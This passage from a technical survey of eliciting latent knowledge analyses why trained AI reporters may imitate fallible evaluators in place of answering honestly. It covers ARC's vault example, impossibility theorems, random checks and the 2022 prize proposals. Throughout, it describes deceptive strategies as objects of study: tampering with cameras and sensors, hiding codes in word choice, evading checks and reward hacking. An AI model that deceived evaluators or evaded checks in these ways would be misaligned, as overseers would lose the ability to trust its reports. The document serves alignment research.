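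| Reported chance that the diamond is there | Expected score against the label | Expected score against the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (direct reporter) | −2.91 | −0.20 |
| 0.97 (human simulator) | −0.13 | −3.33 |

In this case the human simulator has lower loss than the direct reporter, so training on the label pushes towards the human simulator. If one episode in a training set of 10,000 is mislabeled and the two reporters agree on the rest, the human simulator's average score is better by less than 0.0003. But the direct reporter has no advantage on the other episodes to offset this difference. For this reason Christiano and colleagues say that, in a sense, getting the direct reporter requires zero systematic error.

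*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* overstates the argument when it says that if people mark successful deceptions as good, the AI will definitely learn to convince them that the diamond is safe. A training method might favor the direct reporter for some other reason, such as its simplicity, and that preference can outweigh a very small difference in score. Christiano and colleagues expect that any method that favors the direct reporter when the labels are perfect will also work when they are slightly imperfect. For example, a method that needs only 10,000 labels to learn the direct reporter can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

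Random slips do much less harm than predictable mistakes. If people know where the diamond is but press the wrong button 3% of the time, developers who know that rate can correct for it. If the reporter gives only single answers, honest ones still have the best expected score, because the correct label remains the most likely one. The picture trick does more harm because people's mistakes then depend on what the camera shows, which the predictor can forecast.

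Researchers disagree about how much label errors matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about essentially the same problem before the report appeared, focused on them, arguing that the best possible way of predicting the labels will always involve a model of the person who gave them. Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as secondary because they see many promising ways to reduce or tolerate them, and because eliminating them would still leave two reporters with equal loss. The second reason seems stronger, since a developer could get perfect labels and still end up with a human simulator.

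### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks don't reason with one tidy Bayes net. They use the example because of their research method, a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, here training on easy questions. The breaker describes a test case, here the two Bayes nets. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker must find another counterexample; otherwise, the builder must find another strategy.

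The breaker's story doesn't have to be likely, but it must be consistent and physically possible, which rules out some stories. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes an AI that forecasts everything by simulating the world in terms of things like atoms. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then replaced it with an AI that uses coarser concepts that are still unfamiliar to people, and the builder faced the same difficulty again.

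A counterexample must also show a real failure of honesty, meaning that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence that it knows is that it correctly forecasts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened. A quick swap of the diamond for a fake is a fair test, but replacing its atoms one by one over many years is not, because people might reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

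The researchers allow cases in which no person could ever discover the truth. Cotra explained in a reply to readers of the announcement by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that the thief might use technology too complicated for anyone to follow. The case still counts because people understand what it means for the diamond to be gone.

In early 2022 ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for strategies that could handle all its existing counterexamples. *Prizes for ELK proposals* told entrants to expect one very general move from the breaker, who could suppose that you "get what you train for". The breaker assumes that the model gives whatever answers minimize its loss, then asks whether those answers are honest. Under this assumption, the model is like the forecaster in scoring-rule theory, who always maximizes her expected score. A trained reporter may not behave this way, but an entrant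 had to explain why it wouldn't, or why the strategy would work even if it did.

A counterexample shows that a strategy can fail in some possible world, but not how likely it is to fail in ours. The contest announcement acknowledges that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". In *My research methodology*, Christiano writes that an AI will probably eventually hack its cameras to show people a pleasant fiction, but that this is far from certain and might take a long time. Measuring how often training produces human simulators requires experiments on trained models.

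Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can think of a way it could fail, even if that failure may never happen. They fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI could break down soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement. They also find this approach efficient, since they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to program one.

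Critics object that results about such simple imaginary models may not carry over to real networks. *My research methodology* replies that powerful models will probably do some reasoning that resembles Bayesian updating or logical deduction, and that a technique that fails for simple reasoning is unlikely to work for complex reasoning. Christiano had not seen any proposal that relied on complexity to work. This argument is a good reason to want a strategy that handles the two Bayes nets, but it is weaker evidence about what ordinary training does, because real networks may favor direct reporters for reasons the simple case leaves out.

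Researchers can use this method without assuming that the problem is hopeless. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the three researchers hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards one or clearly understand why the problem is hard. In August 2026, Harris and colleagues still described the problem in terms of the same two reporters.

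## The impossibility theorem for training on feedback

The two Bayes nets show how training on easy questions could go wrong for one imaginary predictor. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result for any agent that does well in training, however it works internally. In their setup, developers can reward answers only on the basis of what they observe, but they also want honest answers about what they don't observe.

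### Diagrams of decisions and rewards

The proof uses causal influence diagrams. Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them in *Agent Incentives* to predict how a system will behave after training on an objective.

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and the arrows into it come from what the agent can observe when it chooses. A utility node stands for the reward, and no arrows leave it. The agent's policy maps what it observes to a choice, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected reward.

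In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. The causal diagram alone shows that the best policy can depend on race through the school, even though the model isn't given applicants' race, and that the model gains nothing by using gender.

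Friedl and colleagues apply the diagrams to an agent that reads a snippet of code and answers whether it is correct. Call the true answer Y, the agent's answer D, a human engineer's verdict E, and the reward U. The reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise, so arrows run from D and E to U. No arrow runs from Y to U, because the developers can't write a reward that depends directly on something they don't see. Y can therefore affect the reward only through the engineer. On easy snippets she can tell whether the code is correct, so her verdict matches Y. On adversarial snippets, whose faults are too subtle for her to see, Y is latent and she has to guess.

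Such a change is a distributional shift: one or more variables get their values in a different way. The training data cover only some of the possible shifts. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for every shift, and call it robustly capable if each policy is optimal under its shift. Suppose the wind gauge at a weather station jams and always reads "no wind". If a second station's readings determine the reward, a robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops repeating the jammed gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other instruments.

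### What a capable agent knows

The definition of honesty requires a second diagram, which represents the agent's own beliefs about the world. An answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

where the probabilities come from the agent's diagram and not the true one.

An honest agent can be wrong because it lacks evidence, like the referee whose linesmen err 1% of the time, or because it misunderstands the evidence. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second case with a referee whose linesmen are always right but who believes that someone has bribed them, so he makes an honest mistake and disallows a good goal.

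Theorem 4.1 covers the case where neither problem arises. If the agent's observations always settle the value of Y, then above some level of capability its best guess about Y is always true, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

The proof builds on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) by Richens and Everitt, who both also worked on the impossibility paper. The theorem shows that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. If we gradually change the mix of conditions the agent faces, its best choice switches at certain points. From these points we can work out the probabilities that the choices depend on, and with enough of them we can reconstruct the whole model. When the agent's regret (the expected reward it loses compared with an optimal policy) is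 small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows at most in proportion to it.

If the observations settle Y, the true model gives the right answer a probability of 1. An agent whose probability for that answer is off by less than 0.5 still considers it the most likely. If, for example, the error were at most 20 times the regret, any regret below 0.025 would keep the error below 0.5.

Observations rarely settle a question completely, but the incentive for honesty does not require them to. As long as a right-or-wrong reward tracks the truth, the most probable answer is still the best one to give, even if it is often false.

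### Goals that look the same in training

Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility function as known, so an agent may have an excellent model of the world and still pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does about as well in training as one that has learned to find the cheese. In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

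Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both goals in every training situation. Their Lemma 1 assumes a training method that may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that leads to very different behavior outside training, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes.

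The proof uses an agent that pursues the wrong goal optimally in every possible situation. Because of the ambiguity, its policies in training are also optimal for the intended goal. It therefore counts as robustly capable in training and is one of the agents the method may produce. Outside training, it does very badly by the developers' standard.

The beliefs behind an agent's behavior can be ambiguous too. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how often each of two treatments succeeds, and at what blood pressure. They ask which treatment it will choose for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. Under one causal model that fits everything the AI has seen, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. Under another model that fits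 equally well, the figures are 80% and 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's record alone which model it uses, so nobody can predict its choice. In Lemma 1, the agent's behavior is unpredictable because its goal is unknown, even if its model of the world is perfectly accurate.

### Flawed and flawless evaluators

Two theorems apply these ideas to an evaluator who marks answers. Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

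Suppose the engineer habitually overlooks a certain kind of memory fault. For a snippet that seems to contain one, the agent assigns a 10% chance that the code is correct and a 90% chance that she will mark it correct. Its expected reward is 0.9 for answering "correct" and 0.1 for the honest answer, "incorrect". A capable agent maximizes its reward, so it gives the dishonest answer. If she instead knew the truth about every snippet but pressed the wrong button 10% of the time at random, the expected reward for "incorrect" would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the agent would answer honestly.

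An answer is dishonest only if the agent knows better. Friedl and colleagues' formal theorem requires optimal behavior only in training, whereas Richens and Everitt's result requires good performance under a much wider range of shifts. An agent that performs well only in training might share the engineer's blind spot and sincerely believe that the code is correct. Its answers would still match hers, but they would be mistaken rather than dishonest.

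Theorem 5.2, the impossibility theorem, covers the case where the evaluator makes no such mistakes in training but would make some in a situation outside it. In that case, if the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluator's simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares a goal of giving the most probable true answer with a goal of matching the evaluator.

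| Snippet | In training? | Engineer's verdict | Answer that serves truth | Answer that serves matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Easy, faulty | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Adversarial, faulty | No | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The two goals recommend the same answers throughout training, so the environment is ambiguous between them. They recommend opposite answers on the adversarial snippet. The result then follows from Lemma 1.

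The condition about mistakes outside training is easy to meet, since it takes only one possible situation that would fool the evaluator. Developers also can't avoid this problem by adding the adversarial snippets to the training set with the engineer's verdicts as labels. Her mistakes would then be part of training, and if they were learnable, Theorem 5.1 would apply and the simulator would be the only optimal outcome, rather than just a possible one.

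### Paying an agent and shaping one

Scoring rules can make honesty optimal, and Theorem 5.2 allows for an evaluator who rewards honesty perfectly in training. Even so, training may not produce an honest model, because rewards in training modify the model rather than pay it.

In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at $100 can't do better than bid $100, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. The auctioneer takes her preferences as given and sets rules under which revealing them benefits her, and he has to hand over the painting if she wins. An evaluator who uses a scoring rule likewise assumes that the forecaster wants a high score, and has to pay her.

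Training shapes a model's goals, or at least its behavior. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers hope to ask the trained model a question and get an honest answer without rewarding it. Even if every reward during training is correct, the rewards don't determine what the model will do when no reward depends on its answer.

Suppose an expensive audit will reveal the truth about a few adversarial snippets chosen at random after deployment. A forecaster whose pay depends on the audit has a reason to be honest about every snippet, because the audit could check any of them. A model that has learned to match the engineer has no such reason, since the audit can change its answers only if the developers use the results to retrain it.

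### Training methods that are not indifferent

Friedl and colleagues write in their abstract that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behavior produces an honest agent with certainty. The theorem also requires the strategy to be indifferent. They define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either.

This definition builds part of the conclusion into the premise, since a method that may produce any capable agent may produce a capable simulator. The substantive part of the proof shows that the simulator is fully capable in training, so developers can't exclude it by demanding better training performance. Under this definition, whether a method is indifferent also depends partly on what developers know. If they learned that their method always favors honest agents, it would no longer count as indifferent, even though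 the method had not changed.

Testing the finished agent on more questions is unlikely to supply that knowledge. Developers can mark only the test answers they can check, and a simulator gets these right. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a parallel result about evaluation: if enough hypotheses about an agent fit a finite set of observations, it may be impossible to tell from the agent's behavior which one is true.

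Real training methods do favor some functions over others. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its errors. If telling the truth is simpler for a model than imitating a fallible evaluator, training may favor honesty. But they also expect models to learn systematic errors when a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user, earns a lot of reward. Chance also affected the result in one of their experiments. They rewarded a model for agreeing with users' sums, and each prompt stated how much agreement would be rewarded. They then tested the model with prompts describing an evaluator who gave no credit for agreeing with wrong sums. Across nine runs that differed only in their random seed, the model learned to adjust its answers to the evaluator described in six and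 kept agreeing with wrong sums in three.

Developers can also build a preference into the training objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with an adversary that looks for the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an agent trained to minimize its worst shortfall can't misgeneralize badly within the set of mazes the adversary can choose from. However, they assume that the agent can train in the mazes that reveal the problem and that the reward there is reliable. The second assumption fails for code, where the revealing cases are the snippets that fool the engineer, because her verdicts on them are wrong.

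Their assumption that training only gets close to the best possible score also matters for Theorem 5.1, which guarantees dishonesty only for exactly optimal agents. Suppose that the engineer makes a learnable mistake on one snippet in 10,000, and that training can end anywhere within 0.001 of the highest average reward. An honest agent loses at most 0.0001 on average, so when mistakes are this rare, training might produce either an honest or a dishonest agent.

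Neither theorem gives a probability of failure. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the probability of a related danger. Their proposed predictor estimates the probabilities of statements about the world, and its training data keep "someone claimed x" separate from "x". The predictor would be dangerous if it underestimated the risk of harm in a coordinated way over many questions. They assume that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could start from, and that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one.

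Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to predictors of this kind. The two papers are compatible because Bengio and colleagues' assumptions describe a training method that is not indifferent. But their bound concerns harm, so a predictor could be wrong about a hidden fact without counting as dangerous. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how rare dangerous predictors are, which nobody has measured for a working system.

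### Best guesses and shared variables

Friedl and colleagues study agents that assert a single answer, because language models mostly talk this way. They acknowledge that one could also ask an agent for its probabilities or an expected value, and that honesty would then need a different definition. Under their own definition, an agent that sees a 40% chance of a disastrous fault in some code is honest if it answers that the code is correct.

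Asking for probabilities does not avoid the theorem. With flawless labels, a direct reporter and a simulator get the same score under every scoring rule, as they did in the vault, so the argument for Theorem 5.2 still holds. Random mistakes cause more trouble for probabilities than they did for single answers. If the engineer presses the wrong button 10% of the time, an agent that is certain the code is correct scores best by reporting 90%, unless the developers correct for her error rate.

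The paper also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This removes the problem of translating between the agent's concepts and people's. The simplification makes the impossibility theorem stronger, since unfamiliar concepts would hardly make a guarantee easier to get, but it limits the positive result, Theorem 4.1, to cases where these assumptions hold.

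Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also inherit conditions from Richens and Everitt. The agent's answer must not influence the world in ways that affect its reward. This excludes a vault AI whose answer makes guards respond and whose reward depends on what they find. In its exact form, Richens and Everitt's theorem shows only that the agent has learned about variables that influence its reward, and a hidden fact that leaves no trace in anything the evaluator sees may not be one of these variables. Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 don't need these conditions, because their proofs require only that a capable agent with the wrong goal could exist.

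## Proposals to favour the direct reporter through better data or penalties

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies when a direct reporter and a human simulator give the same answers throughout training and the training method may produce either. Developers can try to remove the first condition by adding training questions on which the two disagree and the right answer is known, or the second by adding a penalty that falls more heavily on the human simulator.

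The case for better data is strong. In the picture trick, the human simulator scored better than the direct reporter only because the picture fooled the people who labeled the footage. If someone had looked at the pedestal, the direct reporter would have scored better. Developers need only enough hard questions with known answers to make telling the truth the easiest way to get them all right, and they can create some of these questions by staging robberies.

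### Better-informed evaluators

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and decides that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct reporter gets it right.

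The human simulator can adapt by imitating an observer careful enough to check for all hundred flaws. It then does as well as the direct reporter on every staged robbery, because a person thought of every trick. It still fails if the AI corrupts the camera's memory through some property of transistors that people don't know about.

Developers could also install extra cameras or seismographs, keep their readings out of the predictor's training, and show them only to the people who label the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that a reporter could work out which sensors probably exist, predict their readings, and answer as a person who had seen them all would. A variant is to train a predictor to forecast the reading of any sensor from its description, then ask it about many sensors that nobody has built. But the predictor has only been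 trained on descriptions of real sensors, so it might take a description of an imaginary one as a sign that something odd has happened to the data. And if the AI tampers with every sensor it finds, the accurate forecast for an imaginary sensor may be a tampered reading.

The people who label the footage could be given more time and AI assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and competent, but object that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process that people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why each protein folds as it does, and think the second might take much more compute to train. They want a solution that needs only slightly more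 compute than the predictor itself. Within that limit, the assistants might never catch up with the predictor, and the reporter could imitate the best-informed people the limit allows.

The most ambitious of these proposals for better data searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them forecast the footage best, instead of giving them explanations. But the resulting picture may contain nothing recognizable as a diamond or a robber, so people who adopted it could forecast the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

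Each of these repairs makes the human simulator wrong about fewer things. If evaluators knew enough to miss nothing important, it would hardly matter which reporter the developers had. The counterexamples show that evaluators might still miss something important, but not how often a real model will know something important that people with good sensors and AI assistants can't find out.

### Checks made after the event

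Evaluators can also investigate later. An AI might show them how to build an X-ray machine, and the X-ray might reveal that the room is empty. The Alignment Research Center describes two ways this can fail. The tampering may extend to the instruments that record the experiment. In an extreme case, the AI has built tiny machines that replace everything in the room with fakes and imitate the result of any test. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make a cracking sound and produce a yolk.

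The AI that designs the experiment might also create the evidence of tampering itself. One could guard against this by trusting only short experiments, assuming that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. This safeguard would fail if tampering for 10N + 100 steps left a scene that takes N steps to expose. People could expose a simple attempt of 200 steps in 10. An attempt of 3,100 steps would take 300 to expose, which is longer than it would take to tamper with an untouched vault and then reveal it, so more extensive tampering would look less suspicious.

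### Checks made at random

Checks are expensive, so developers may check only some answers, chosen at random. Suppose a forecaster believes that the diamond is there with probability p and reports r. With probability k the evaluator inspects the vault and pays the quadratic score. Otherwise she pays a fixed amount F. The forecaster's expected payment is

−k[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)] + (1 − k)F

For any k above zero, this is highest at r = p. The forecaster must not know in advance whether the evaluator will check, and the report must not affect the chance of a check.

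Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study this arrangement for students who grade each other's essays. A teaching assistant regrades some essays, and students whose grading nobody checks receive a fixed reward. If the checks are frequent enough to make reading the essay worth the effort, honest grading can be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for each student whatever the others do. Two of them had already used such a system in a large class over three years, and reported that it worked well.

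The best report changes if the evaluator replaces the fixed payment for unchecked answers with a score against a label based on the footage. If the forecaster assigns probability m to that label being "there", the best report is the weighted average kp + (1 − k)m. In the picture trick, p is 0.05 and m is 0.97.

| Share of answers checked | Best report with a fixed payment otherwise | Best report with label-based scores otherwise |
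|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.96 |

A fixed reward does not train the model to prefer one answer over another, so the first scheme amounts to training only on the checked answers. These are chosen at random, so they are a fair sample of all the answers.

Rare checks also give a weaker incentive. With a human forecaster, the evaluator can compensate by raising the payments, since only the expected payment matters. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that this works less well in training. They trained a small model on the scores of a weaker reward model, a network that imitates judgements of quality. In a random share of cases, they replaced the score with the average from two stronger reward models, and penalised the model if the weaker one's score was much too high. The size of the penalty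 times the chance of a check was the same in every version with checks. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to its answers from before this training 66.6% of the time without checks, 67.2% with a 2% chance of a check and a large penalty, and 71.4% with a 20% chance of a check and a small penalty. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few heavily penalised answers dominated each update.

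They also tried checking only suspicious answers, those that the cheap reward model rated much higher than another did. This worked about as well per check as random checking. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for suspicion, as if the model were learning to avoid checks, but the excess over random checking was within the margin of error. In all these experiments the checker was another model, so the checks could reveal only what that model could judge.

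In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) used checks that revealed whether an answer was correct. Their model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules, but the automatic marker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After ordinary training, the marker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from the errors. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer.

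A quarter was probably enough because every prompt offered the same shortcut, which made the errors very similar. The proof that the method works assumes that the checks cover every accepted error the model might make. If they don't, a model could stop copying hints but keep using a different trick that no check had caught.

Random checks don't solve the picture trick if the thief can fool the inspector as well. The result of an inspection is one more observable, so if the thief has left a perfect fake on the pedestal, the highest-scoring report is the probability that the fake will pass inspection. If nobody can inspect some kind of case, k is zero there and every report earns the same fixed reward.

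### Penalties on the reporter's workings

In the 2022 contest announcement, ARC suspected that better data would not be enough and that developers would have to score how the model works as well as what it answers. If every label is right, the direct reporter and the human simulator have the same loss, so any penalty that is even slightly larger for the human simulator makes the direct reporter the better solution. But it is hard to find a property that always distinguishes the two.

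One proposal is to penalise complexity, since the direct reporter needs only a dictionary, while the human simulator needs people's whole theory of the world. Developers could shorten the dictionary further by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, such as where diamonds are. But the dictionary still grows with the predictor. If the predictor reasons about fields, the dictionary may have to define atoms in terms of fields, molecules in terms of atoms and solid objects in terms of molecules before it can define diamonds. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the human simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough.

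A penalty on computing time is more promising, because looking up an answer may be quicker than simulating a person. With a bigger predictor, the answer takes longer to find, but the predictor also does more reasoning that the direct reporter can reuse. The penalty favours the human simulator if the reasoning that people would do is easy on all the training questions. Making the questions harder may not help, because some hard problems, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, defeat both reporters. The three researchers left open whether a clever set of questions could give the direct reporter a lasting advantage in speed.

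Developers could also discourage reliance on the predicted footage by penalizing a reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it uses. The predictor must compute what happens in the vault before it can compute what the camera will show. Suppose a thief puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond, and the screen tears after the thief has gone. The direct reporter can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator also needs the predictor to compute whether the screen will tear.

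This fails when people's beliefs can be predicted before the truth can be known. Suppose a very competent thief rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will predictably believe the diamond is safe, though the thief may not yet have decided whether to take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe can then answer "there" before an honest reporter can answer.

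Christiano and colleagues also consider how the reporter behaves with other predictors. The direct reporter's dictionary fits only one predictor, while the human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with many. But a human simulator can avoid a penalty on this versatility by first checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it isn't. The check is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of a huge number of atoms obeying a few laws would be.

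Checking a reporter's answers for consistency can help expose a human simulator. If a reporter reports tampering that people can see, but reports none in a nearly identical case where they can't see it, the evaluator has reason to suspect a human simulator. To pass such tests, a human simulator must give false answers that fit together across many cases. This may take more computation than answering truthfully, but Christiano and colleagues found no proof that it must.

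### The 2022 prize round

The contest brought in 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* list 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. In the first round, according to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the judges considered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. A proposal could win a prize even if the judges thought of a new counterexample that defeated it.

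Several entrants suggested rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, and the judges gave the best of these proposals an honorable mention. If two cases have identical footage but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct reporter gives different answers. A reporter can defeat this proposal by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that people would consider possible. If people would give the diamond a 70% chance of being there, this reporter answers "there" for about 70% of internal states and "gone" for the rest, regardless of where the diamond is. It makes no mistakes on the training questions, because the evaluators are confident about those and it has nothing to randomize.

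To rule out useless variation, other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. The winning entries prevented this by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. But a reporter could still hide its code in answers about things the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Excluding questions about the moon would not remove all such questions, because the footage also leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera.

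Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. Suppose thieves trying to steal a diamond raise a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct reporter gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator's answer changes from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". However, a small change in the predictor's internal state can correspond to a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" hardly alters the state but reverses its meaning, so the direct reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

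Another winning proposal was to start with a predictor so simple that the direct reporter is the easiest one to learn, then strengthen the predictor gradually. At each stage, updating an honest reporter might be easier than switching to a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that begins to model the world in a second, very different way. The reporter then needs a new way to translate that part of the predictor into human terms, and attaching a human simulator to it may be easier.

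Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. That could well be false for today's models, and where it is, a modest penalty might be enough. But any penalty has to rely on some such assumption about how the model stores the truth. Moya and colleagues prove this for a marker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the accepted answers fall into two groups, one correct and one wrong, then swapping which group is correct would not change the marks, the model or any quantity calculated from them. Any adjustment that makes wrong answers rarer in one case would therefore make correct answers rarer in the other. The Alignment Research Center later tried a different approach, which tests whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason (*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*).

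### Evaluation-Conditioned Training

Harris and colleagues accept that training feedback will be flawed and tell the model how it is flawed. In Evaluation-Conditioned Training, each training prompt describes the evaluator whose standards determine the feedback. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model will have learned how the standard for a good answer depends on the evaluator, and will apply this to the better one.

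In their experiment on political bias, the researchers trained a version of Llama, an open-weight language model, on another model's answers to 6,480 prompts. The other model wrote them from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and each training prompt stated the position. The researchers then tested Llama with a label that was not in the training data, "UNBIASED", followed by a short description. In the other experiment, with users' sums, the sums were one-digit additions. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, from 33% to 100% in training and 0% in the test.

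Both experiments included one comparison model trained without labels and another trained with shuffled labels. The table also shows the original models before this training.

| | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed on political questions | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| False-positive rate (agreeing with wrong sums) | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
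| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels helped in both tasks, but the political model was still less even-handed than the original, so the labels undid only part of the damage from the biased data. The answers were in the style of the model that wrote the training data, and a related model from the same company graded them. Harris and colleagues treat these results as only indicative. In the arithmetic task, the averages for correct labels include the three runs in which the model kept agreeing with wrong sums.

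The arithmetic result also required less generalization than it seems to. When the user's sum was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing this out and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing, depending on the stated suggestibility. Training therefore already rewarded the truth more for half of that range. Without suggestibility labels, the two answers received the same reward on average, so training gave the model little incentive to tell the truth. The model trained with labels could learn to be truthful with less suggestible evaluators, and the test required it to extrapolate to evaluators who were even less suggestible.

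The 2022 prize judges warned that under proposals to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, a model might learn "ideal evaluator" as just a better-informed person. It might then imitate an evaluator further along the series, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. Labeling each answer with its place in the series, much as Harris and colleagues do, makes it harder for the model to imitate a single evaluator throughout. But the simplest solution may then be to model how the data was produced at each place, and the model might treat a place that never occurred in training as a mistake.

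In the vault example, the labels might describe evaluators who saw one camera, three cameras, or ten cameras and an X-ray. A model could learn to answer as someone with the stated equipment would. If asked to answer as an ideal evaluator, it might imagine a person with every possible sensor, but the tiny machines would still fool that person. Developers could instead describe an evaluator who knows where the diamond is. Both interpretations of an ideal evaluator give the same answers wherever the developers can check, so training won't necessarily favor the one they want.

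Harris and colleagues discuss the related worry that a model will ignore the description of an evaluator it considers implausible. They are uncertain, but expect the model to give the description some weight because it is often the model's best information about the evaluator. They also argue that describing flawed feedback accurately is easier than giving flawless feedback, and that the method can be useful without solving the whole problem. A better-informed simulator would catch more robberies than an ordinary one, but neither of their tasks could distinguish it from a direct reporter, because neither included a fact that the model knew and even a well-informed evaluator would get wrong.

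## Scoring reports against other reports: peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum

Better data and random checks both require the evaluator to know some of the right answers. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have developed a family of methods, called peer prediction, that work without any known answers. The evaluator asks several people about the same thing and scores each report by how it relates to the others.

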